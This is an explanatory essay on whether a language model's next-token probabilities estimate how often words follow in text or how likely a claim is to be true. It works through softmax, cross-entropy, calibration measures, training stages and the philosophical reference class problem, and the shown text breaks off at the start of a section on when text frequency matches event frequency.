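# What a language model's token probabilities are calibrated to: frequency in text or chance of truth

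## How next-token probabilities are trained and how calibration is measured

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, called a token. A chatbot generates text by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Engineers also often use the probabilities to measure how sure a model is, treating an answer with probability 0.95 as safer than one with 0.55. Whether this is justified depends on what the probabilities estimate, which researchers disagree about.

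Suppose a model receives the words "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7. The 0.7 could be read as an estimate of how often writers who have written those words continue with "Canberra". It could also be read as the chance that the claim is true, in which case it looks too low, since Canberra is the capital. If the developers have trained the model further to answer users, the 0.7 may only reflect how strongly that training rewarded the reply "Canberra", and may not estimate anything. To call the number a frequency, one has to specify which cases to count over and which property to count in them. How the model is trained narrows these choices considerably.

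### Tokens, softmax and temperature

*Context Collapse* (2026) defines a token as a discrete unit of text, typically a word, part of a word or a single character. Its example is "un", "der" and "stand", which a model may treat as separate tokens. Each model has a fixed, finite list of tokens, called its vocabulary. A token's probability is the probability the model gives to that token coming next, given the text so far.

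The network inside the model does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one number for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. A function called the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. Exponentials are positive, and dividing by their sum makes them add up to 1, so any set of logits yields a probability distribution. The logits affect the probabilities only through their differences. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" were the only two tokens and the logit for "Canberra" were about 0.85 higher, their probabilities at $T = 1$ would be 0.7 and 0.3.

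Whoever runs the model can change the temperature after training. At $T = 0.5$ the same two logits give 0.84 and 0.16, and at $T = 2$ they give 0.60 and 0.40. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that as $T$ goes to zero the top option takes all the probability, and as $T$ grows without bound every option approaches an equal share. The ranking of the options never changes. A 0.7 produced by changing the temperature is therefore different from a 0.7 at temperature 1, and the question here is what the 0.7 at temperature 1 means.

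A longer string gets its probability from the chain rule, which multiplies the token probabilities along the way:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A model whose vocabulary has no single token for "Canberra" might write it as "Can" and then "berra". If "Can" has probability 0.71 and "berra", given "Can", has probability 0.99, the word has probability 0.71 × 0.99, or about 0.70. If a full stop follows with probability 0.5, the word with its full stop has probability of about 0.35. Each further token lowers the product or leaves it unchanged, so long sentences have tiny probabilities whether or not they are true. Models also have a special token that marks the end of a string (*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, 2025), and its probability is multiplied in like any other.

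The same characters can usually be split into tokens in many ways. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) counts 78 ways for the string "Hello, world". The exact probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to split it. In what follows, "Canberra" is a single token, which simplifies the arithmetic without affecting the argument.

### Cross-entropy loss and its optimum

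Training starts with random parameter values. The training program runs the model over existing text and, at each position, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.36 for a token that had probability 0.7, 4.6 for one that had 0.01, and infinite for one that had zero. The program adds up the losses over the text and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the total. This procedure is called gradient descent. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) puts the number of parameters in modern models between a billion and a trillion.

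What probabilities would make this loss as low as possible? Take a lead-in with only two continuations. A share $q$ of the texts continue with the first and a share $1-q$ with the second, and the model gives the first a probability $p$. The expected loss is

$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Its derivative is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$. Setting this to zero gives $q(1-p) = (1-q)p$, which simplifies to $p = q$. The second derivative is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so this is the only minimum.

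Suppose the training data contain 1,000 texts with the words "The capital of Australia is", of which 700 continue with "Canberra" and 300 with "Sydney". (In real text, many writers would continue with "a", "not" or "located", so some of the probability would go to those tokens too.) The second column below gives the average loss for several values of $p$. The other two columns give the average score under two alternative ways of scoring the model, where higher is better.

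| Probability given to "Canberra" | Cross-entropy loss | Zero-one score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.632 | 0.70 | 0.540 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.70 | 0.580 |
| 0.80 | 0.639 | 0.70 | 0.620 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.70 | 0.660 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.70 | 0.696 |

The loss is lowest at $p = 0.70$. A model that put 0.99 on the true capital would have more than twice the loss, because each of the 300 "Sydney" texts would contribute 4.6. The calculation depends only on how many texts give each answer, so the best value of $p$ would still have been 0.70 if the 700 writers had been the mistaken ones.

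The result holds for any number of possible continuations. *TokenPB* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, proves this with Gibbs' inequality, which states that $-\sum p \log p \le -\sum p \log q$ for any two distributions $p$ and $q$, with equality only when they are the same. So the average loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals the distribution of the data. Because the texts in the example continue the same five words differently, the lowest average loss for any model given only those words is 0.611, not zero.

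Statisticians have a name for penalties that behave this way. A scoring rule is any formula that gives a forecaster a number based on the forecast and on what then happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster whose best judgement is the distribution $Q$ can never expect a better score by announcing some other distribution $P$, and strictly proper if announcing anything else makes the expected score strictly worse. They write scores as rewards, so the logarithmic rule is $\log p$ of the outcome that occurred, and they trace it back at least to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. Flip the sign and it is cross-entropy loss. (The sign is pure convention, and as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, most of the recent literature prefers losses.)

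The last two columns of the table show what can go wrong when a score is not strictly proper. The zero-one score gives one point if the option with the highest probability happens, and splits the point in a tie. It is proper but not strictly proper, because 0.60 and 0.99 get the same score, and a model trained on it would have no reason to settle on 0.70. The linear score, which is the probability placed on the outcome, is worse. It keeps rising until $p = 1$, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery call it improper "despite its intuitive appeal". The Brier score, which is based on squared error, is strictly proper, as is cross-entropy.

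Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best forecast is the distribution of the outcomes, whatever those outcomes are. In next-token training, the outcome is the token that came next. If the same rule were applied to a list of claims labeled true or false, the best forecast would be the share of claims labeled true.

### Calibration and how to measure it

The optimum describes a perfect model, and nobody has one. To see how close a real model comes, researchers check its probabilities against frequencies. A model is calibrated if, of the cases to which it gives 70%, 70% have the property counted. Guo and colleagues use the example of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, where confidence means the probability on the model's top choice: 80 of them should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

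$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

This version applies only to the top choice. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats it as a slightly weaker, more practical substitute for the full condition, which also requires the probabilities of all the other options to match their frequencies. The meaning of "correct" depends on the test. In a test on running text, the predicted token is correct if it is the one that came next. In a quiz, an answer is correct if it matches the answer key, which lists the answers that the test's makers treat as correct.

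A finite test rarely contains many cases with exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort the predictions into bins and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share correct. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. To get a single number, they take the gap in each bin, weight it by the bin's share of the cases, and add:

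$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

This is the expected calibration error, or ECE. $B_m$ is the set of cases in bin $m$, and $n$ is the number of cases in all. Here is an invented model on a quiz of 1,000 questions:

| Confidence bin | Questions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
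| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. The model is overconfident, since its confidence exceeds the share correct in every bin, but the ECE does not show this because it discards the sign of each gap. It also averages over differences within a bin. The 300 questions in the middle row could be 150 on geography with 80% correct and 150 on history with 40%, so whether a model is calibrated always depends on the class of cases considered.

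Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain the link between loss and calibration with a simple case in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence on all those questions would reduce the loss. With two options per question, lowering it to 60% would reduce the average loss on them from 0.696 to 0.673. Long training against cross-entropy should find improvements this simple, and a model with no such improvements left is calibrated. The argument does not require the model to be close to perfect.

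A strictly proper loss gives good reason to expect calibration but doesn't guarantee it, because the loss must be low on new cases and training lowers it on the training data. Calibration therefore has to be measured. Guo and colleagues tested networks that sort small photographs into 100 kinds of object. A 5-layer network of an old design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, nearly all of it from overconfidence. Once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by pushing its confidence towards 1, and that confidence is unwarranted on new images. In one training run, the loss on test images got worse even as the error rate improved from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues brought the ECE down to 1.26% without changing the network, by choosing a single temperature on held-out images. Large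 networks are not necessarily overconfident, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found newer families of image classifiers that are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

Uninformative forecasts can also score well on calibration. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated several weather forecasters over 10,000 rounds. One saw the current state of the atmosphere and issued the ideal forecast each time. Another, the "climatological" forecaster, ignored the current state and issued the same long-run distribution every time. The two looked alike on a standard graphical check of calibration, but they differed in sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are. Gneiting and colleagues recommend seeking the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. *Regularising Deep Networks with Deep Generative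 Models* (2019) points out a similar problem for classifiers: predictions drawn evenly at random bring the ECE close to zero on a test set with equal numbers of each class.

The equivalent language model would ignore the preceding text and give each token a probability equal to its share of the corpus. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, the model would give it a 5% probability at every position, and "the" would be the next token at 5% of those positions. The model would be perfectly calibrated, but the text it generated would be incoherent.

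The Canberra texts illustrate the same point with less extreme models. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 texts come from reference works, where 475 continue with "Canberra", and 500 come from forum posts, where 225 do. One model does not distinguish the sources and assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 in every text. Another uses the earlier text to identify the source and assigns 0.95 in the reference works and 0.45 in the forum posts. Both are calibrated over the 1,000 texts, but the second has an average loss of 0.443, compared with 0.611 for the first. The loss therefore reflects the extra information about the source, which the calibration error misses. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) warns against substituting one measure for the other, since a model's probabilities can be far from the true ones and still be calibrated. The second model also gives "Canberra" two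 different probabilities depending on the source, which would be odd if it were estimating whether Canberra is the capital.

### The stages of training

Developers train a chatbot's model in stages, not all of which use cross-entropy. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text using cross-entropy loss. The result is a base model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code. They released the data and intermediate versions from every stage. A base model does little more than continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, one of the largest open base models, the words "The president of the united states in 2006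 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with loosely connected text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the properties of the year 2009.

Developers now add selected and machine-written material to the ordinary text used in pretraining. The extra 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3 deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the 20 trillion pretraining tokens include machine-written questions paired with correct answers. Adding such material doesn't change the loss function, but it can change the share of texts that continue with "Canberra".

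Developers next do supervised fine-tuning, which continues training with cross-entropy loss on a much smaller set of example replies. The loss is again lowest when the model's probabilities match the distribution of the data, but the data are now replies that somebody selected as helpful. Wagner and Abend (2026) stress in *Express Your Doubts* that this distribution need not match that of the pretraining text.

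Reinforcement learning uses no target text. The model writes replies, each reply receives a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters to raise the expected reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that developers have trained to predict which replies people prefer. Where a program can check the result, for instance by running code or comparing a final number, developers can reward correct answers directly. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the Mellum 2 developers did this because every prompt allowed an unambiguous check and they could avoid the noise of a trained reward model. Some developers also use direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists it as an alternative to reinforcement learning. The Olmo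 3 models went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

Training on a reward has a different optimum from training on cross-entropy. Suppose a checker awards 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". A model that writes "Canberra" with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p$, which is highest at $p = 1$ whatever the 1,000 texts contain. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model's distribution, as Wagner and Abend describe, so the final probability is a compromise between maximizing the reward and keeping the pretrained probability.

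## The reference class problem and the two choices behind any frequency

In the Canberra example, one calibrated model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 in every text, and another gave it 0.95 in reference works and 0.45 in forum posts. Each number is a correct frequency for a different set of texts. A reference class is the set of cases used to calculate a frequency. The reference class problem is the difficulty of choosing which class should determine the probability for a particular case. Philosophers have worked on this problem since the nineteenth century without settling it.

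### Which class a case belongs to

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, using the example of the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, will live to sixty-one. Venn wrote in the 1876 edition that every single thing has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes observable in it", so it belongs to any number of classes. John Smith belongs to the classes of Englishmen, fifty-year-olds and consumptives, which have different survival rates.

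Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, advised in 1949 using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This works well when one class lies inside another. Most birds fly, but penguins don't, so anyone who knows that Tweety is a penguin should ignore the figure for birds.

Reichenbach's rule works less well when classes merely overlap. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Of the 10 boy scouts there, 9 paid, and of the 3 Canadians, 2 paid. The chance that Alfred, a Canadian boy scout, paid is 1% if he counts as a spectator, 90% as a scout and 67% as a Canadian. Neither the scouts nor the Canadians are a subset of the other group, so the rule doesn't settle whether to use 90% or 67%. Thorn reports in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that Reichenbach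 thought one could only collect data on the overlap in such cases. That doesn't help here, because Alfred is the only Canadian scout.

One also cannot keep narrowing the class until it fits perfectly. Loui (2013) considers the chance that the Mets win their next baseball game in *Computing Reference Classes*, a 1986 workshop paper that later went online. One could use their home games, or only those with a certain pitcher, and so on down to the class of games identical to this one. That last class contains only the game in question, so anyone who knew its win rate would already know the result.

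A narrower class can also be constructed to give a misleading frequency. In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) give the example of Eric, who has jaundice. 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis, but Eric also belongs to a narrower class: all the jaundiced patients without hepatitis, plus Eric himself. The hepatitis rate in that class is close to zero, and the statistics supporting it are excellent. Some philosophers therefore ban classes built with "or". But Bacchus and colleagues point out that this ban would also exclude useful medical statistics, such as a single figure for how often Tay-Sachs disease occurs in babies from either of two populations.

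Wesley Salmon wanted a class that nobody could usefully divide any further. Salmon (1977), in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, calls a class $A$ homogeneous for a property $B$ if

$$P(B \mid A \text{ and } C) = P(B \mid A)$$

for every permitted way $C$ of selecting members of $A$. Suppose an expert and a beginner fire at the same target in irregular order. The class of all their shots is not homogeneous for hitting the bull's-eye, because selecting the expert's shots raises the hit rate. The word "permitted" is needed because selecting the hits themselves would split any mixed class. Salmon allows selection by a computable rule or by earlier events. He excludes selection by later events, such as picking out the days with fatal accidents by reading the next day's newspaper.

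Few everyday classes pass this test. Even coin tosses fail, since the state of the coin just before it lands helps to predict the result. Salmon's best candidate was the decay of uranium-238 atoms, because physicists know of no further relevant difference between the atoms. He wrote "No one knows for sure" about whether any mixed class is truly homogeneous. A forecaster couldn't confirm it from finite data either, since, as Roth and Tolbert note, that would require checking every possible division of the class.

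### Rules for choosing between classes

Henry Kyburg started from the statistics people have and looked for rules to choose among them. The three rules in *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (Kyburg, 2013), another paper from the 1980s that went online later, include the subset rule and the supersample rule. The subset rule is close to Reichenbach's. If half the balls in a room are black, but ball 18 is in an urn where 80% are black, the rule gives an 80% probability that ball 18 is black. The supersample rule prefers a larger sample to a smaller one contained in it.

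His "Bayesian" rule takes account of how somebody picked the case. Suppose the room has 100 balls, 50 of them black, in ten urns. Nine urns hold four black balls and one white ball each. The tenth holds the other 55 balls, 14 of them black. For a ball picked at random from the whole room, the chance of black is 0.50. If someone first picks an urn at random and then a ball from it, the chance is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{14}{55} \approx 0.745$$

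The balls are the same, but the reference class now consists of draws made in two steps. Similarly, a sample of questions used to test a language model and a sample of web pages can contain the same facts in very different proportions.

Real statistics are approximate, so Kyburg used intervals. Bacchus and colleagues illustrate this with someone who knows that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but only that between 0% and 99% of magpies do. Under Reichenbach's rule, this person would use the interval for magpies, which is nearly useless. Kyburg instead uses the more precise interval when it lies inside the less precise one, because the two do not conflict. If they do conflict, he uses the interval for the narrower class.

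Overlapping classes remain a problem. In Kyburg's example, 90% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans are pacifists. For someone who is both, with no data on Republican Quakers, his rules return the uninformative interval from 0 to 1. Bacchus and colleagues object that new information can therefore destroy a good estimate. If all we know about Fred's risk of heart disease is that he has high cholesterol, and 15% of people with high cholesterol develop the disease, his probability is 0.15. If we then learn that Fred also smokes heavily, and that 9% of heavy smokers develop heart disease, Kyburg's system changes his probability from 0.15 to "anywhere between 0 and 1". Kyburg and a co-author acknowledged the difficulty in *A Modification to Evidential Probability* (2013) and tried to repair it.

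Thorn argues that one can often do better by combining the two rates. His method takes every pair with one member from each class, keeps the pairs in which both members have the property or both lack it, and counts how many of those have it. If the rates are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the result is

$$\frac{r_1 r_2}{r_1 r_2 + (1-r_1)(1-r_2)}$$

Loui had given an equivalent formula. In Thorn's example, Robert lives in a south-facing apartment, where 60% of residents own cars, and on the third floor, where 40% do. The formula gives a 0.5 probability that he owns a car, which seems reasonable. For Fred, however, it gives a heart disease risk of 0.017, far below both 15% and 9%, even though smoking and high cholesterol each raise the risk.

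This is because the formula implicitly treats 50% as the normal rate, so two rates below 50% count as two pieces of evidence against heart disease. If the rate in the whole population were 5%, and the two conditions occurred independently both among people who develop heart disease and among those who don't, Fred's risk would be about 25%. No formula that uses only the 15% and the 9% can distinguish these situations. Doing so requires either data on the overlap or an assumption about it.

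### Hájek's argument that every interpretation has the problem

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem arises for the rival definitions of probability as well as for the frequency definition.

On the classical interpretation, a probability is the number of favorable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, which requires a choice of what to treat as equally possible. For a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, the chance that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2 if all lengths are equally possible, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are. On the logical interpretation, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, so it changes with the evidence and with the language used to describe it. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a physical arrangement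 to produce an outcome, and one can describe the same arrangement in more or less detail.

On the subjective interpretation, a probability is somebody's degree of belief, so John Smith's doctor simply has whatever degree of belief she has. Hájek agrees that a version requiring only that a person's beliefs fit together avoids the reference class problem. But he counts it among the "no-theory theories", because it doesn't explain why anyone should rely on such a number. If the theory also requires beliefs to match observed frequencies, the doctor has to decide which frequencies to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that relabeling probabilities as credences, another word for degrees of belief, leaves open what should constrain them.

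Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion. Textbooks usually start with the plain probability of $A$ and define the probability of $A$ given $B$ as the ratio $P(A \text{ and } B)/P(B)$. On Hájek's view, John Smith has one chance of reaching sixty-one given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and the two don't contradict each other. This removes the puzzle about what his real probability is. Hájek concedes that a practical problem remains, since an insurer still has to choose which condition to use.

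One reply is that a person's knowledge objectively determines the right class. *Knowledge and Uncertainty* (2013), which draws on Kyburg's system, takes this view and treats probability as a relation between a statement and a body of knowledge. Two people can then disagree about John Smith only if they know different things. The reply is good but incomplete, because it depends on rules for getting from knowledge to a class, and Kyburg's rules gave no useful answer for the Quaker Republican.

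Bacchus and colleagues reject the search for a reference class, which they see as part of one proposed solution rather than part of the problem. They treat every possible world that fits the agent's knowledge as equally likely, and take the share in which a statement holds as its probability. This method always uses all the evidence. But the possible worlds are ways of interpreting the agent's vocabulary, so a different vocabulary can change the result, much as the choice between length and volume did for the cubes.

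This fits a language model's token probabilities in one respect, since each is explicitly conditional on the preceding text. But that condition alone doesn't establish what each is the probability of.

### Making many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem is easier for predictors that make huge numbers of predictions, such as insurers and language models. They agree that data cannot determine the probability for one individual, but data can show when a predictor's numbers are wrong on average over some large class.

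They call a model $f$ consistent with a class $S$ if its average prediction over $S$ is close to the share of $S$ that has the property. With $F(e)$ equal to 1 if case $e$ has the property and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance, the condition is

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(e) \mid e \in S] - \mathbb{E}[F(e) \mid e \in S]\,\bigr| \le \epsilon$$

A model is multicalibrated if it meets this condition for every class in a chosen collection. The classes may overlap, so one model can be right on average for scouts and also for Canadians. They may also depend on the model's output, such as "all cases given 0.7".

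Suppose a model gives 100 answers a probability of 0.7 each. Fifty are on geography, and 45 of those are right. The other fifty are on folklore, and 25 of those are right. In total 70 are right, so the model is calibrated over the whole set, but its confidence is 20 points too low on geography and 20 points too high on folklore. Changing the probabilities to 0.9 for geography and 0.5 for folklore makes it calibrated on each topic and lowers the average squared error, the Brier score, from 0.21 to 0.17.

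Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who introduced multicalibration in 2018, showed that one can repeat this kind of correction for any collection of sufficiently large classes. Each correction lowers the Brier score by an amount that depends on the sizes of the gap and the class. Since the score can't go below zero, the process must end, and the resulting model is consistent with every class in the collection.

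Two models can pass all these checks and still disagree. Divide the 100 questions again, by length:

| Questions (25 of each kind) | Right answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, geography | 20 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Long, geography | 25 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Short, folklore | 18 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Long, folklore | 7 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Both models average 0.90 on geography, 0.50 on folklore, 0.76 on short questions and 0.64 on long ones, which match the shares of right answers. Yet their probabilities differ by 0.16 on every question. Roth and Tolbert resolve this by using the disagreement to define a new reference class. Here it is the 50 questions where model A gives a higher probability than model B, which are the short geography and long folklore questions. A averages 0.70 on them and B averages 0.54, so whatever the true share is, at least one average must be off by 0.08 or more.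 Of the 50 answers, 27 are right, or 0.54, so model A's average is 0.16 too high. Lowering A's probabilities by 0.16 on these questions and raising them by 0.16 on the others gives model B's probabilities.

With real data, 50 questions would be too few to rule out luck. Roth and Tolbert estimate what it takes to get two fairly accurate models to agree to within 0.05 on 95% of cases. Ignoring constant factors, it takes about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 examples. The number of examples doesn't grow with the amount of detail recorded about each case.

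This still does not give any one question its own probability. Model B gives 0.28 to each long folklore question, but it might be right on 60% of those about Irish folklore and do much worse on the others. Oliver Buchholz argued in 2023 that neural networks can sometimes avoid this problem because they learn from very detailed descriptions without overfitting. Roth and Tolbert disagree, and their evidence seems strong. Equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same person.

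Their result also assumes that both models are predicting the same property over the same population, and this limit matters more for language models. If one model predicts which word a text uses next and another predicts which claims are true, each can be right about its own subject, and no amount of data on their disagreements will show that either should change.

### The reference class and the counted property

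A frequency therefore depends on two choices. One is the reference class. The other is the counted property, meaning what one counts within the class. The philosophers above mostly took the property as given: John Smith lives to sixty-one or he doesn't. For a language model it is just as open as the class. The same 0.7 for "Canberra" could be an estimate of any of these frequencies:

| Counted property | A natural reference class | What decides each case |
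|---|---|---|
| The string continues the document | Documents containing the same preceding words | The words that the writer wrote next |
| The answer matches an answer key | Test questions whose answers the model gives 0.7 | The key |
| The claim is true | Claims to which the model gives 0.7 | The facts |
| The reply is rewarded | Replies to this prompt, or to similar ones | A checking program or a reward model |

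The last row needs a small adjustment when rewards are scores, since one then takes an average instead of a frequency.

These properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. Kazakhstan's capital was called Astana until 2019, then Nur-Sultan until 2022, and is now called Astana again. Suppose a quiz still uses an answer key from 2021, and a model answers "Astana". The answer is true, but it doesn't match the key, so a program that checks answers against the key would give it no reward. How often documents continue that way depends on how many of them date from those three years.

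One can change the class or the property without changing the other. Moving from all 1,000 texts to the reference works changes only the class, and a longer prompt can narrow the class in the same way. Counting how many of the 1,000 texts have an eight-letter next word changes only the property. That count includes every "Canberra" and no "Sydney", so the frequency is again 0.70, although the property has nothing to do with capitals. Matching frequencies are therefore weak evidence that two people are counting the same thing.

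Calibration depends on which property we count as much as on the reference class. A model that is calibrated on trivia questions when we count how often its answers match an answer key might not be calibrated on the same questions when we count how often web pages give each answer.

### Why one settled claim has no middling frequency

The reading in the table's third row, the chance that the claim is true, has its own difficulty, because checking the same settled claim repeatedly can only give a frequency of 1 or 0. Canberra is the capital of Australia, so the claim that it is the capital counts as true for all 1,000 texts, even if every writer had put "Sydney". The claim that Sydney is the capital counts as true for none of them.

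The same follows from taking the narrowest class, which contains only this claim. As Thorn notes, the frequency in a class with one member is 0 or 1, so nobody could use it to estimate whether the claim is true without already knowing the answer. This class resembles Loui's class of games identical to the next one, except that the claim's truth is already settled.

Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, describes determinists as people who think a class is homogeneous only if all its members have the property or none do. Salmon was not a determinist about physics, and a uranium atom may really have an intermediate chance of decaying in the next hour. But if we select, from any mixed class of claims about present capitals, the ones that an accurate atlas lists, the share of true claims rises to 1. That leaves no intermediate frequency that could belong to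 an individual claim.

A probability of 0.7 for a settled claim therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a class of different claims. If a model gives 0.7 to 100 claims and 70 of them are true, 0.7 is the correct frequency for those 100 claims. One may use that frequency as a guide to the Canberra claim. Kyburg (1991) takes this approach in *Evidential Probability*, where he argues that every statement is equivalent to some statement for which there are relevant statistics. For example, "Canberra is the capital" could be equivalent to "the next claim on the list is true". But the claim is also on a list of geography claims, where the share of true claims might be 0.9, so the reference class problem returns.

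The 0.7 could instead be a degree of belief. A person who is unsure about Australia can be 70% confident of something that has been settled for a century, because the uncertainty is in the person. Whether a language model has degrees of belief is disputed. Even if it does, Hájek's question still applies. Someone who wants to rely on the 0.7 needs a reason to think it is better than 0.4, and the obvious reason would be the model's record on some class of claims.

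## The view that token probabilities estimate frequency in text

The oldest interpretation of token probabilities is that they estimate frequencies in text. On this view, the 0.7 probability for "Canberra" estimates how often "Canberra" follows the preceding words in text, whether or not it completes a true claim.

### The argument from the loss

The main argument for this view is that pretraining compares a model with text and with nothing else. The loss at each position depends only on the model's probabilities and on the token that came next. As Aboulalaâ (2026) puts it in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, "no term in its objective refers to the world". The average loss splits into two parts:

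$$L(\theta) = H(P) + D(P \,\|\, P_\theta)$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the text, and $P_\theta$ is the distribution of a model with parameters $\theta$. The entropy $H(P)$ measures how much the text varies and does not depend on the model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves the corresponding result for whole documents. In the example of the 1,000 texts about Australia, the entropy is 0.611. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 had a loss of 1.389, of which 0.778 came from the divergence, and further training would lower that probability towards 0.70.

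Facts affect a model's token probabilities only through what people write. If Sydney were Australia's capital but people had written exactly the same texts, the same training run would produce the same token probabilities.

The history of language models also supports this view. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) traces the field to a 1951 paper by Claude Shannon, who treated English as a sequence of letters with probabilities. For decades afterwards, language models were tables of counts. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the simplest ones set each word's probability to its share of all the words in the text. To take the preceding word into account, their builders divided the number of times the pair of words occurred by the number of times the first word occurred. If "Australian" occurred 5,000 times in a body of text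 and "Australian capital" 50 times, "capital" had a probability of 0.01 after "Australian", and nobody took that number for the chance that a claim was true. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this method as computing probabilities "in a frequentist manner". Neural networks have since replaced the tables, but *Large Language Models* (2023) still defines language models by how they approximate the distribution of a large body of text.

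Some philosophers of AI hold the same view. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) considers a model that completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". He argues that the user has really asked which words are likely to follow that sequence in the public body of English text. He applies the same reasoning to "Twinkle twinkle", which the model completes with "little star", and to a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring. The model produces all three completions in the same way, even though the first is true of the real world, the second is from a nursery rhyme and doesn't state a fact, and the third is true only in Tolkien's novels.

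Shanahan therefore calls it a "profound category mistake" to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, he adds, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would be knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense. Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) take a milder position, arguing that patterns of language use contain much of what words mean and that models capture the statistical outlines of these patterns.

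Text frequency can still be related to what happens in the world. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations* cites a 2003 study in which Keller and Lapata compared word-pair probabilities from a large collection of web text with people's judgments of how plausible the pairs were. For frequent pairs, the rank correlation was 0.6. A defender of the text view can accept this, since people often write about things that happen. It remains an open question when an event's frequency in text equals its frequency in the world.

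### When text frequency equals event frequency

In a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Wagner and Abend answer this by describing how a fact gets into text. A writer observes the world, or part of it, and forms beliefs. The writer's goals, such as informing readers or guessing correctly, determine how those beliefs turn into words. Errors can enter at either step.

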